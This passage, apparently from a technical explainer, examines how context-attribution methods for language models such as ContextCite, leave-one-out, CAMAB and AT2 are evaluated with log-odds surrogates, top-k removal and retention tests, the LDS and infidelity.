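The top sentence in the King Crimson example had a weight of 1.82. The expected fall in log-probability when it is removed depends on how likely the response was with the full context:

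- 0.05 if the response had a probability of 0.99
- 0.42 if it had a probability of 0.9
- 1.73 if it had a probability of 0.1

If a response was nearly certain to begin with, a small drop in its probability after a high-scored sentence is removed is not evidence against the surrogate. Averaging the drops over many responses gives such cases little weight.

Weights are also hard to compare between models. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B the same question, the sentence with the album's release date got a weight of 7.96, compared with 1.79 for the 8B model. The larger model may have depended more on that sentence. It may also have assigned its answer a higher probability, and log-odds rise steeply as probability approaches 1. The two models worded their answers differently, too.

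### Total and per-token log-probability

Cohen-Wang and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of all tokens in a statement. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear surrogate to the average token log-probability. The number of tokens T is fixed within one response, so dividing by T changes only the scale. The LDS, R² and Pearson correlation stay the same, while the RMSE and the unpenalized weights shrink by a factor of T. The log-perplexity used in the SPEX and ProxySPEX tests is this average with the sign reversed, so their R² values would be the same for total log-probability. They would also be nearly the same for log-odds if the response stays unlikely under all masks.

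The LASSO penalty has to be chosen again whenever the target changes, because it does not scale with the weights. ContextCite's penalty shrinks each weight by about 0.04, which changes the odds by only 4%. If the target is instead per-token log-probability for a 50-token response, a source that adds 1.5 to the total log-probability has a weight of 0.03, which the same penalty would set to zero.

Total log-probability and the average per token can lead to different conclusions when comparing responses of different lengths. Suppose a 40-token sentence contains a one-token name, and an ablation lowers only that token's probability, from 0.9 to 0.001. The total log-probability falls by 6.8, but the average falls by only 0.17, the same as if every token had become 16% less likely. However, if totals are averaged over a dataset, long responses can dominate the result.

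Published drops are therefore not comparable unless each paper says whether it reports a total or an average per token. With 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B per response on HotpotQA, Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.521 after removing the top sentence chosen by their method, and 0.429 after removing ContextCite's. If 0.521 is a total, the response keeps 59% of its probability. If it is an average per token, a 20-token response becomes about 34,000 times less likely. The paper's main text doesn't specify which it is, but the sizes of the drops suggest an average. Removing five sentences from a news article lowered the summary's score by only 1.13, while the top weight for a single summary sentence in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' gambling example was 34.3.

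This result doesn't establish that log-probability is a better target than log-odds, which ContextCite fits, because Pan and colleagues changed more than the target. Their method also chooses each mask based on earlier results instead of drawing it at random, and it uses Bayesian regression instead of LASSO. They attribute ContextCite's lower scores to LASSO needing more masks.

A direct test would fit the same kind of surrogate to probability, log-probability and log-odds on the same masks, convert all predictions to a common scale and score them on the same held-out ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report no such test, and Pan and colleagues' comparison with ContextCite can't replace one. The support for log-odds comes from the argument about bounds and from plots of surrogates fitted to 256 masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe these surrogates as broadly faithful. This seems a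 reasonable basis for using log-odds by default, but it doesn't show how much log-odds improves accuracy.

### When the model gives no probabilities

All of these targets need the probability of the original response under each mask. Pan and colleagues note that many, but not all, commercial services provide token log-probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) points out that an ablation can make the original tokens very improbable, so a service that returns only the few most likely tokens at each position may omit them.

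The alternative is to let the model write a new answer under each mask and measure how similar it is to the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* describes several such targets. One is BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two texts by the similarity of their context-dependent vectors, and another uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier to judge whether one text entails the other. Where reference answers exist, one could also record whether the new answer is still correct.

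Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of target in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B about 15 short facts about a person, asked for a biography, and fitted LIME surrogates to up to 1,000 masks per prompt. One version predicted the total log-probability of a sentence in the biography, and the other predicted the BERTScore between that sentence and a newly written biography. The model then wrote biographies from the selected facts alone and from the remaining facts alone, and an NLI classifier measured how well each preserved the original sentence. The difference between the two scores was 0.149 for the log-probability version and 0.131 for BERTScore, so on this task losing access to probabilities lowered the result only slightly. However, the facts were separate and explicit, which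 probably makes attribution easier than in ordinary documents.

Text similarity has the clear advantage of tolerating paraphrase. If an ablation leads the model to express the same idea in other words, the probability of the original wording falls sharply, and a surrogate fitted to that probability treats the change of wording as a loss of content. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their log-probability version. However, similarity measures may also tolerate errors. In one of the paper's examples, the facts gave a birth date in 1969 and the model wrote 1968. That one-digit change makes the statement false but might barely lower a similarity score.

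Generating new answers also adds noise that rescoring avoids. If the model samples its answers, the same mask gives a different result each time, so even a perfect surrogate has an R² below 1. If the model always picks the most likely token, the randomness goes away but the target becomes coarse. An answer whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.6 is still the most likely one, so the text does not change and the ablation appears to have no effect.

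The invariance of the LDS also does not extend to these targets, because similarity is not an increasing function of the original response's probability. Rezaee and colleagues' results show how much the choice of outcome can matter. They repeated the comparison of selected and remaining facts using two other outcomes, cosine similarity between sentence vectors and log-probability rescaled so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt scores 1. Total and per-token log-probability give the same rescaled score because the token count T cancels. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and four ways of choosing the facts, including simple string matching and the paper's own trained interpreter.

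| Method | NLI | Cosine similarity | Rescaled log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME fitted to BERTScore | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |

String matching ranks last of the four on NLI but first by a wide margin on log-probability. Rezaee and colleagues attribute its high log-probability scores to verbatim phrasing, since string matching selects facts that share words with the original sentence.

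Similarity and entailment scores usually lie within fixed limits, so a linear surrogate has the same problem with them as with probability. Taking log-odds also solves it for the NLI score, which Rezaee and colleagues compute from two raw scores, z_ent for entailment and z_con for contradiction, as e^{z_ent}/(e^{z_ent} + e^{z_con}). The log-odds of this score are z_ent − z_con. BERTScore is not a probability, so its log-odds would have no such meaning, and Rezaee and colleagues fit their surrogate to the raw score.

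## What do removing the top-scored passages and keeping only them show?

Rezaee and colleagues compare the selected facts with the remaining ones. This requires only a ranking of the sources, so tests of this kind work for attention weights and text similarities as well as for surrogates.

If S is the set of the k highest-scored sources, the top-k drop is

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus S, Q)$$

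Top-k retention is how much of the response survives when S is the whole context. One way to measure it is the loss

$$\text{loss}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid S, Q)$$

If removing the top-scored passages, S, causes a large drop, the model needs S even when it has the rest of the context. If keeping only S causes almost no drop, S is enough without the rest.

Both tests predate context attribution. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues defined them in *ERASER* (2019) for text classifiers, using seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the words that an explanation selects. Sufficiency is the fall when the classifier sees only those words. The names can mislead because a good explanation has high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency.

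DeYoung and colleagues repeated both tests with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results to avoid relying on a single k. On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the evidence people had marked, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.129.

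### When one test succeeds and the other fails

Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. In one context, sentence A names the director and sentence B gives her birthplace, so the model needs both. In another, A and B each state the answer, so either is enough. The response has a probability of 0.9 when the context contains enough information to answer and 0.01 otherwise. The attribution method ranks A first and B second.

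| Context | Without A | With A alone | Without A and B | With A and B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model needs both sentences | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Either sentence is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

If the model needs both sentences, the ranking passes the removal test at k = 1 but fails the retention test. If either sentence is enough, it fails the removal test and passes the retention test. No other ranking would do better in either case, and at k = 2 this ranking passes both tests in both cases. A failure at small k may therefore come from how the sources combine rather than from a mistake in the scores.

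This makes a small drop hard to interpret. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measures how well such drops distinguish between claims a model took from retrieved text and claims it already knew, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. ContextCite, with 64 ablations per claim, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The paper attributes these low scores to redundant evidence, which keeps the drop small whichever source the model used.

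### What the tests leave out

Neither test depends on the size of the scores. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) calls such metrics value-agnostic. In the King Crimson example, the three highest weights were 1.82, 1.79 and 1.71, so the surrogate predicts that removing those three sentences divides the odds of the response by about 200. The measured top-3 drop would be the same if the surrogate had predicted a factor of 2 or a million. Testing the weights themselves requires comparing the predicted drop with the actual one.

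The top-3 drop also doesn't test the order of the three sentences or the scores of any below them. The average TyDi QA context has 166 sentences, so a top-5 test gives no information about the order of the other 161. Some of those may have negative weights, meaning they made the response less likely, and neither test checks whether those weights are right.

A larger k makes the test less strict. If a response depends on two sentences, a method can rank them anywhere in its top five and still get the full top-5 drop.

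### Leave-one-out and the best achievable drop

A method's top-1 drop is the leave-one-out effect of the source it ranks first. Leave-one-out ranks the source with the largest effect first, so no method can beat it at k = 1. It requires one run of the model per source, although there are approximations, such as AttriBoT, which Trinh and colleagues tested. For the algorithm by Liaw and colleagues, the number of runs depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt, provided their stability assumption holds.

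Leave-one-out loses this guarantee at k = 2. Two small models from Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why. Treat their four inputs as sentences and the output as the response probability:

$$f_{\text{OR}} = 0.7\,(v_1 \lor v_2) + 0.3\,(v_3 \lor v_4), \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = 0.7\,(v_1 \land v_2) + 0.3\,(v_3 \land v_4)$$

The OR model needs at least one sentence from each pair, and the AND model needs both sentences from each pair. With all four sentences, each model's output is 1. In the OR model, removing any single sentence doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out scores all four at zero and its top two are arbitrary. Removing two at random lowers the output by 0.17 on average, while removing sentences 1 and 2 lowers it by 0.7. In the AND model, leave-one-out ranks sentences 1 and 2 highest, but removing 1 and 3 lowers the output more.

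A linear surrogate fitted to all 16 masks gives weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 for both models. The table compares the surrogate's top two sentences with the best possible pair.

| Model | Drop without the top two | Largest drop for any pair | Output with the top two alone | Highest output for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| AND | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the OR model, the surrogate finds the best pair to remove, which leave-one-out cannot do. But the best pair to keep has one sentence from each group. No pair of sentences is best for both tests in either model.

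Raw drops are therefore hard to compare between models. Edin and colleagues remove the sentences one by one and average the drop in output over all four steps. The best possible order in the OR model scores 0.6, which is lower than the 0.65 for the worst possible order in the AND model. They also tested real classifiers on the same dataset and found that the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second. To make scores comparable, they rescale each one so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1.

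Finding those limits takes many runs. The average HotpotQA context has 42 sentences, which allow 11,480 sets of three and about 850,000 sets of five. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one step at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. If the search kept a single candidate, choosing three of the 42 sentences would take 123 runs, but like leave-one-out, it can fail when sources repeat each other. A random baseline needs only a few runs, each with k sources chosen at random.

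### ContextCite and the bandit study

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the top-1, top-3 and top-5 drops for each sentence of a response, using the same datasets and models as their LDS comparison. As in that comparison, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline when given at least 32 ablations. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, only tie with it. Their baselines did not include random selection.

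Pan and colleagues did include a random baseline when they tested their own method, CAMAB, in 2025. CAMAB treats the choice of masks as a multi-armed bandit problem, which means dividing a limited number of trials among options with unknown payoffs. It estimates each sentence's weight and tracks the uncertainty in that estimate. Before each run, it draws a plausible weight for every sentence and keeps the sentences whose drawn weight is positive. It then uses the result to update its estimates. This concentrates the runs on subsets that are likely to support the response.

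The table gives their top-k drops for Qwen2.5-7B, with a budget of 40 runs per response. SHAP here means Kernel SHAP.

| Dataset | k | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 0.650 | 0.628 | 0.541 | 0.041 |
| HotpotQA | 3 | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.107 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.972 | 0.948 | 0.867 | 0.184 |
| CNN DailyMail | 1 | 0.442 | 0.393 | 0.365 | 0.112 |
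| CNN DailyMail | 3 | 0.998 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.330 |
| CNN DailyMail | 5 | 1.371 | 1.285 | 1.192 | 0.570 |
| TyDi QA | 1 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.496 | 0.107 |
| TyDi QA | 3 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.719 | 0.269 |
| TyDi QA | 5 | 1.081 | 1.072 | 0.792 | 0.436 |

These are averages per token, according to an appendix to the paper. A drop of 0.917 means a typical token keeps about 40% of its probability, compared with 90% after removing three random sentences.

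On CNN DailyMail, removing three random sentences produces a third of CAMAB's top-3 drop, probably because a summary uses material from all over the article. On HotpotQA, random removal produces only 12% of CAMAB's drop. ContextCite's top-3 drop on CNN DailyMail is 84% of CAMAB's, or 76% after subtracting the random drop from both.

The comparison omits the best achievable drop, although at k = 1 leave-one-out would find it in about 42 runs on an average HotpotQA context and 32 on an average CNN DailyMail article, against a budget of 40. CAMAB's advantage over SHAP also seems to be mostly speed. With 100 runs per response from Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, SHAP overtook it at k = 3 (0.704 against 0.693) and k = 5 (0.747 against 0.730).

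ContextCite's low results are harder to explain, particularly as Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found it ahead of Kernel SHAP. If LASSO needs more masks, as Pan and colleagues suggest, its results should improve quickly as the budget grows. Pan and colleagues measured the BERTScore between the original response and one generated without the top-scored sentence, where a lower value means a bigger change. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, going from 20 to 60 runs lowered this value from 0.668 to 0.527 for SHAP but only from 0.605 to 0.598 for ContextCite. Differences in setup may have contributed, since the targets differed and Pan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their own machine but used a commercial service for the other methods.

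### Better answers from a shorter context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested retention by measuring the quality of new answers. Llama-3-8B first answered each question from the full context. They then scored the sources with ContextCite, using 256 runs, and had the model answer again from only the top-scored sources. They used 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and compared the answers with reference answers using F1, a measure of word overlap. Keeping only the top 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA, or the top 8 to 128 on Natural Questions, raised the average F1.

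F1 can rise only if some answers change. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right with the full context and 650 with the shortened one, at least 50 answers must have changed from wrong to right. The scores are supposed to explain the original responses, including the wrong ones, so keeping the sources that fully account for a wrong answer should lead the model to give it again. By that standard, each of the 50 corrections is a case where the kept sources failed to reproduce the original answer.

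Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model may find the right sentences but misread them because of irrelevant text around them, so removing that text improves the response. This is plausible, but it implies that the irrelevant text influenced the original response. Faithful scores should reflect that influence, unless it is spread across so many sentences that none of them reaches the top k.

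The design of the experiment also weakens the link to the scores:

- On HotpotQA, they kept every document that contained a top-scored sentence, so the model saw more than the top k.
- Natural Questions articles have 103 sentences on average, so keeping 128 leaves many of them untouched.
- They compared the shortened contexts only with the full ones. Selecting sentences that resemble the question, without running the model at all, might also have raised F1.

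In a related experiment, they gave the model only the top-scored sources and asked whether its own answer was correct. It judged more accurately than it did with the full context. This shows that the sources help to check the answer, which is closer to corroborating it than to contributing to it. A direct retention test would measure the probability of the original response given only the top sources. Neither of their two metrics, the top-k drop and the LDS, does this.

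### If search can maximize the score, what does a high score prove?

Anyone who can run the model can search for the ranking that scores best on these tests. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes searches for explanations with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Zhou and Shah optimized both together by maximizing comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The output for the full text cancels in this difference, leaving the average gap between the output with only the top words and the output without them, much like the score that Rezaee and colleagues used.

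Zhou and Shah tried their beam search on a classifier of movie-review sentences, which averaged 19 words.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

LIME covers 89% of the gap in comprehensiveness between a random ranking and the searched one, and leave-one-out covers 56%. The search was also slightly faster than LIME, even with 100 candidates. Zhou and Shah therefore ask why anyone who judges quality by these metrics would use LIME.

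The search may exploit quirks of the classifier. For example, deleting a word might have a large effect in one fragment of the sentence and almost none in others. To test for this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, which should ruin a ranking that depends on such quirks. The searched ranking lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but still scored higher.

They also retrained classifiers on data with random labels and inserted text that revealed the label, so that the classifier had to rely on the insertion. When the insertion was a single word, the search, LIME and leave-one-out all found it every time. When it was a whole sentence, the search ranked 67% of the inserted words at the top, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for a simple gradient method. The gradient method did this well even though its comprehensiveness in the earlier test was only 0.327, the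 lowest apart from random. A classifier may need only part of an inserted sentence, so the ideal score may be below 100%. Still, a method's removal score was a poor guide to how well it found the known cause.

A high score shows that the model's output depends on these words under these deletions. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know which three sentences the answer needs, and a search is a good way to find them. The score doesn't show that the ranking is right about any other deletion. Zhou and Shah point out that people who test a classifier hide the correct labels from it, whereas removal tests use only the model, the text and the ranking, all of which an explanation method has beforehand. They recommend judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, and by that standard the F1 gains from shortened contexts are evidence that ContextCite is useful.

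A high top-k drop is more informative about a surrogate than about a ranking found by searching for a large drop, because fitting the surrogate does not maximize the drop. Fitting also uses very different masks from the top-k test. In a context of 42 sentences, a mask that keeps each sentence with probability 1/2 removes three or fewer sentences about once in 355 million draws.

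## Is it circular to test on the same kind of ablations used for fitting?

The masks in a held-out test come from the same distribution as the fitting masks, so the test can look circular. People who call it circular may have any of four objections in mind:

- Someone scored the surrogate on the masks used to fit it.
- The test masks are new, but they follow the same rule as the fitting masks.
- A comparison between attribution methods uses a criterion that one of the methods optimizes.
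- Fitting and testing both assume that removing a source shows how much the model used it.

New masks are enough to test fairly whether one surrogate fits one language model, but not to compare a surrogate fairly with other attribution methods. They also can't establish that removing parts of the context is the right way to measure how much the model uses them.

### Scoring on the fitting masks

A regression can match the data it was fitted on even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a context has 42 sentences, the average for HotpotQA, and the log-odds under 64 random masks are pure noise. Ordinary least squares with d weights and n fitting masks then has an average R² of d/(n − 1) on those masks, which here is 42/63, or 0.67. Its R² on new masks would be around −2. With 256 fitting masks, R² is 0.16 on the fitting masks and about −0.2 on new ones. With 43 fitting masks or fewer, the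 regression can generally match every result exactly.

A LASSO penalty narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) recommend separate ablations for fitting, tuning and testing. They knew of no LIME implementation that did this, so LIME's explanations could overfit to a small number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues' proposal to estimate faithfulness from LIME's own samples has the same flaw.

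### Scoring on new masks from the same distribution

A test is circular if its result is certain before anyone runs it. The result on new masks isn't certain, because the language model may behave in a way that no set of surrogate weights can describe.

Suppose two passages, A and B, each contain an instruction to reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the model would answer "yes" without either passage, then "no" is likely only when exactly one is present, because two reversals cancel out.

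| Passages kept | Log-odds of "no" | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 0 |
| B only | 3 | 0 |
| Both | −3 | 0 |

Each passage raises the log-odds by 6 when the other is absent and lowers them by 6 when the other is present. The average effect is zero, so the best linear surrogate has zero weights, predicts a probability of 0.5 for every mask, and has a held-out R² of 0. A surrogate fitted to only 32 masks would do slightly worse, because chance imbalances between the four groups would give A and B weights of about 1 or −1.

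With the full context the model answers "yes", and the log-odds of that answer are the same numbers with the signs reversed. Deleting either passage lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.05, so both passages matter a great deal, yet the surrogate attributes none of the answer to them. The held-out R² of 0 shows that something is wrong. An R² of 0 can also mean that the answer hardly depends on the context, but here the log-odds have a standard deviation of 3, which rules that out.

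Some other tests are circular. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a faithfulness measure that checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the full input and its output for a baseline. Methods that guarantee this property, such as Shapley values, pass automatically, and other methods lose points. In the example above, the Shapley values of A and B are both zero, and the log-odds are the same whether both passages are kept or neither is. The scores therefore pass perfectly, even though they miss both effects.

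Another example is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the effects of deleting each word on its own. In Zhou and Shah's movie-review tests, leave-one-out got exactly 1.000 on this measure because its scores are those effects, so the result is not evidence in its favor. LIME got 0.527, which does measure how far its scores are from single-deletion effects.

### Comparing methods by what one of them optimizes

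ContextCite has a weaker form of the same advantage when the comparison uses random half-removals. Fix any distribution of masks, and let s(v) = b + w·v be the prediction from any linear scores w, whether they come from attention weights, gradients, text similarity or anything else. Let s* be the prediction that unpenalized least squares approaches as the number of fitting masks grows.

1. Least squares minimizes the mean squared error, so no linear prediction has a higher R² than s*.
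2. The squared Pearson correlation between the log-odds g and s is, as before, the R² of s after the best change of scale and intercept. A rescaled linear prediction is still linear, so this R² can't exceed that of s*.
3. The scale and intercept of s* are already the best ones, since otherwise changing them would reduce its error. Its squared correlation therefore equals its R².

In symbols, as long as s* predicts anything at all,

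$$\text{corr}(g,s)^2=\max_{a,c}R^2(a\,s+c)\;\le\;R^2(s^*)=\text{corr}(g,s^*)^2$$

So with enough ablations, a least-squares surrogate can't lose to attention or gradients on R² or Pearson correlation, whatever the language model does.

The LDS uses ranks, so the proof doesn't quite apply to it. In the earlier example of the unusual name, scores fitted to probability had a much higher LDS than the best fit to log-odds. But predictions that correlate well with the actual values usually rank them well too, so ContextCite is partly guaranteed to beat attention on the LDS. That result alone is weak evidence that its scores are good.

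The proof shows only that s* is the best linear prediction, so the size of the score is still informative. In the example of the two reversing instructions, even the best linear prediction has an R² of 0. The number of ablations needed for a good score is informative too. With 32 ablations and 98 sentences, a surrogate is far from the limit that the proof describes, and a good heuristic could easily beat it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 ablations were enough to match or beat the baselines, which the proof did not guarantee.

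Park and colleagues made good use of this asymmetry in training-data attribution. They treated datamodels as an "oracle" and asked how closely methods that need less compute could approach it. Their method, TRAK, could match datamodels on an image task and a language task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. A benchmark that favors the oracle does no harm in this comparison, because nobody is using it to claim that the oracle is better.

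The LDS also favors additive methods over those that model combinations of sources. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) scores each fitted model by the LDS of its Shapley values and by the rank correlation of its direct predictions. The two scores are identical for a linear model, at 0.341 in one experiment. They can differ for a model with interactions, and the paper calls the LDS insufficient as the only measure of such a model. In the example with the reversing instructions, a surrogate with a term for the pair predicts all four results exactly, but its Shapley values are zero, so its LDS is undefined.

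Rankings optimized for one criterion can also do well on others. Zhou and Shah worried that their searched rankings, which maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, would do badly on related measures. On one of these, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes, the searched rankings averaged 25.2%, compared with 28.1% for LIME, the next best (lower is better). They scored 0.438 on correlation with single deletions, behind both LIME and leave-one-out. Random rankings came first on another measure, a result Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the measure.

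The top-k drop is this kind of outside check for ContextCite, so ContextCite's good results on it are better evidence for its ranking of sources than its lead on the LDS.

### How the choice of removals decides the winner

A least-squares surrogate is guaranteed to have the lowest squared error only under the ablation distribution used to fit it. For example, suppose sentences A and B state the same fact and C adds separate information. The log-odds are −2 with none of them present, rise by 4 if at least one of A and B is present, and rise by 1 if C is present.

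| Method | Scores for A, B and C | Correlation with log-odds over random half-removals | Correlation of scores with single-removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on half-removals | 2, 2, 1 | 0.83 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0.28 | 1 |

Deleting A or B alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out correctly identifies C as the only sentence whose removal matters by itself. But A and B matter more on average when random halves of the context are missing, and the least-squares fit correctly reflects this. Which method scores better therefore depends on the ablations chosen for the test.

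Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made this dependence explicit with a measure called infidelity. It is the mean squared gap between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here x is the input, Φ is the vector of scores, and I is a random change drawn from a distribution that the user chooses. In the case of context attribution, x is a vector of ones for the full context, I has a 1 for each removed source, and f can be the log-odds. Infidelity is then the mean squared error in predicting the drop from the full context. The scores that minimize it have an exact formula:

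$$\Phi^*=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr]$$

Minimizing infidelity is also a least-squares fit, but unlike ContextCite's, it has no free intercept, so the prediction must be exact when nothing is missing from the context. In the earlier two-sentence model, where A and B state the same fact, ContextCite's kind of fit gave each sentence a weight of 3. Minimizing infidelity on the same four masks gives each a score of 2. Both answers are optimal under their own criteria, and they differ only because of this constraint.

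Yeh and colleagues proved that several existing methods each give the best explanation for some choice of I. The best explanation is leave-one-out when I removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values when I removes sets of features weighted as in Kernel SHAP, and the gradient when I changes one feature by a tiny amount.

One of their new methods, tested on image classifiers, minimizes infidelity for the removal of random square patches. On CIFAR-10, with patches removed, it had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and at least 13.93 for the gradient-based methods. They describe this as expected, since the method optimizes that measure directly. When they switched to SHAP's own perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

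Yeh and colleagues also ran a test that didn't score explanations by infidelity. They trained two classifiers on images that had a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and judged which half the classifier was using. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three gradient-based ones. Random guessing would give 50%. The study was small, and its removals took out either the left or the right half of the image, the same distinction participants had to make. The result supports using infidelity when the removals match the user's question, but it isn't evidence for any fixed choice of removals.

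Han and colleagues showed more generally that eight explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out and several based on gradients, all fit a simple function to the model near one input. The methods differ in how they measure error and in their neighborhood, which is the distribution of changed inputs they use. No explanation can be accurate in every neighborhood unless the simple function can match the model everywhere.

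To prove this, let d be the smallest worst-case error, across all inputs, that any simple function of the allowed kind can achieve. Every such function then has an error of at least d on some input. So however accurate an explanation is in its own neighborhood, someone can find an input where its error is at least d and build another neighborhood around that input.

For the two-sentence model, d is 1.5 in log-odds, and the least-squares surrogate has an error of this size on every mask. Any linear surrogate with a smaller error on one mask has a larger error on another. For example, a surrogate with zero weights and an intercept of 3 is exact for the full context and both single removals, but it is off by 6 when both sentences are removed.

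The theorem doesn't establish whether the neighborhood where an explanation fails is one anybody cares about. It is also vacuous when d is 0. If the log-odds are a sum of separate effects, the same weights are best for every mask distribution that can identify them, so the tester's choice among those distributions doesn't matter.

Han and colleagues found the same reversal in a network trained to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, where a smaller change was better. LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out were among the best methods when the researchers replaced features with zero, but plain gradients and a smoothed version of them did best when they added random noise instead.

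### AT2, a surrogate tested on new responses

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* is a useful test case because its method, AT2, learns from one set of responses and is scored on another. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights for how much a token draws on earlier tokens. Some heads are more useful for attribution than others. For a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head of Phi-3.5-mini gave high weights to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text.

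AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ and scores source i as

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where a_{ℓh}(i) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 coefficients. They stay the same for every response.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* learns them from 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 runs of the model. Each mask keeps each source with probability 1/2, and the ablation blocks attention to the missing sources. Training maximizes the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the log-odds of the response. After training, attributing a new response requires no ablations.

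The evaluation measured the LDS and the top-5 drop for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 other examples from each of four datasets: CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset with several documents per question. AT2 beat average attention and a gradient baseline. It also performed about as well as ContextCite's kind of surrogate with a substantial number of ablations, even though that surrogate is fitted separately to each response. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because AT2 did about as well when trained on a general instruction-following dataset as when trained on the task itself, and it worked for whole sentences after training only on single tokens.

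AT2 is not scored on the masks used to fit it. Its roughly one thousand coefficients are fitted to 64,000 ablation results, none of which come from the test responses. Its test is also harder to pass than one with new masks for the same response, because it would have shown whether coefficients that worked on the training examples failed on new articles and questions.

It only partly avoids the advantage of being judged by its own criterion. Correlation with log-odds under random half-removals is close to what the LDS measures. Average attention is the special case of AT2 in which all heads have the same coefficient, so with enough training data from the same task, AT2 should beat it on this kind of test almost automatically. Other results were less predictable:

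- The coefficients learned from general instructions had no guarantee of working on news summaries or multi-document questions.
- By the proof above, a separate fit for each response has the highest possible correlation once it has enough ablations. AT2 could have fallen far short of it.
- Training didn't optimize the top-5 drop.

Neither the loss nor the LDS depends on the scale of the scores, so a user can't read an AT2 score as a change in log-odds without first fitting a scale to some ablations.

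The objection to removal itself applies fully to AT2. The paper uses ablations as ground truth for both training and evaluation, and the top-5 drop is also a removal test. The only outside evidence comes from an experiment on 4,000 HotpotQA questions. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers, as judged against reference answers, more than pruning with a separate surrogate fitted to 32 ablations did. But as with ContextCite's pruning experiment, better answers are evidence of usefulness rather than faithfulness.

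### If contribution means the effect of removal

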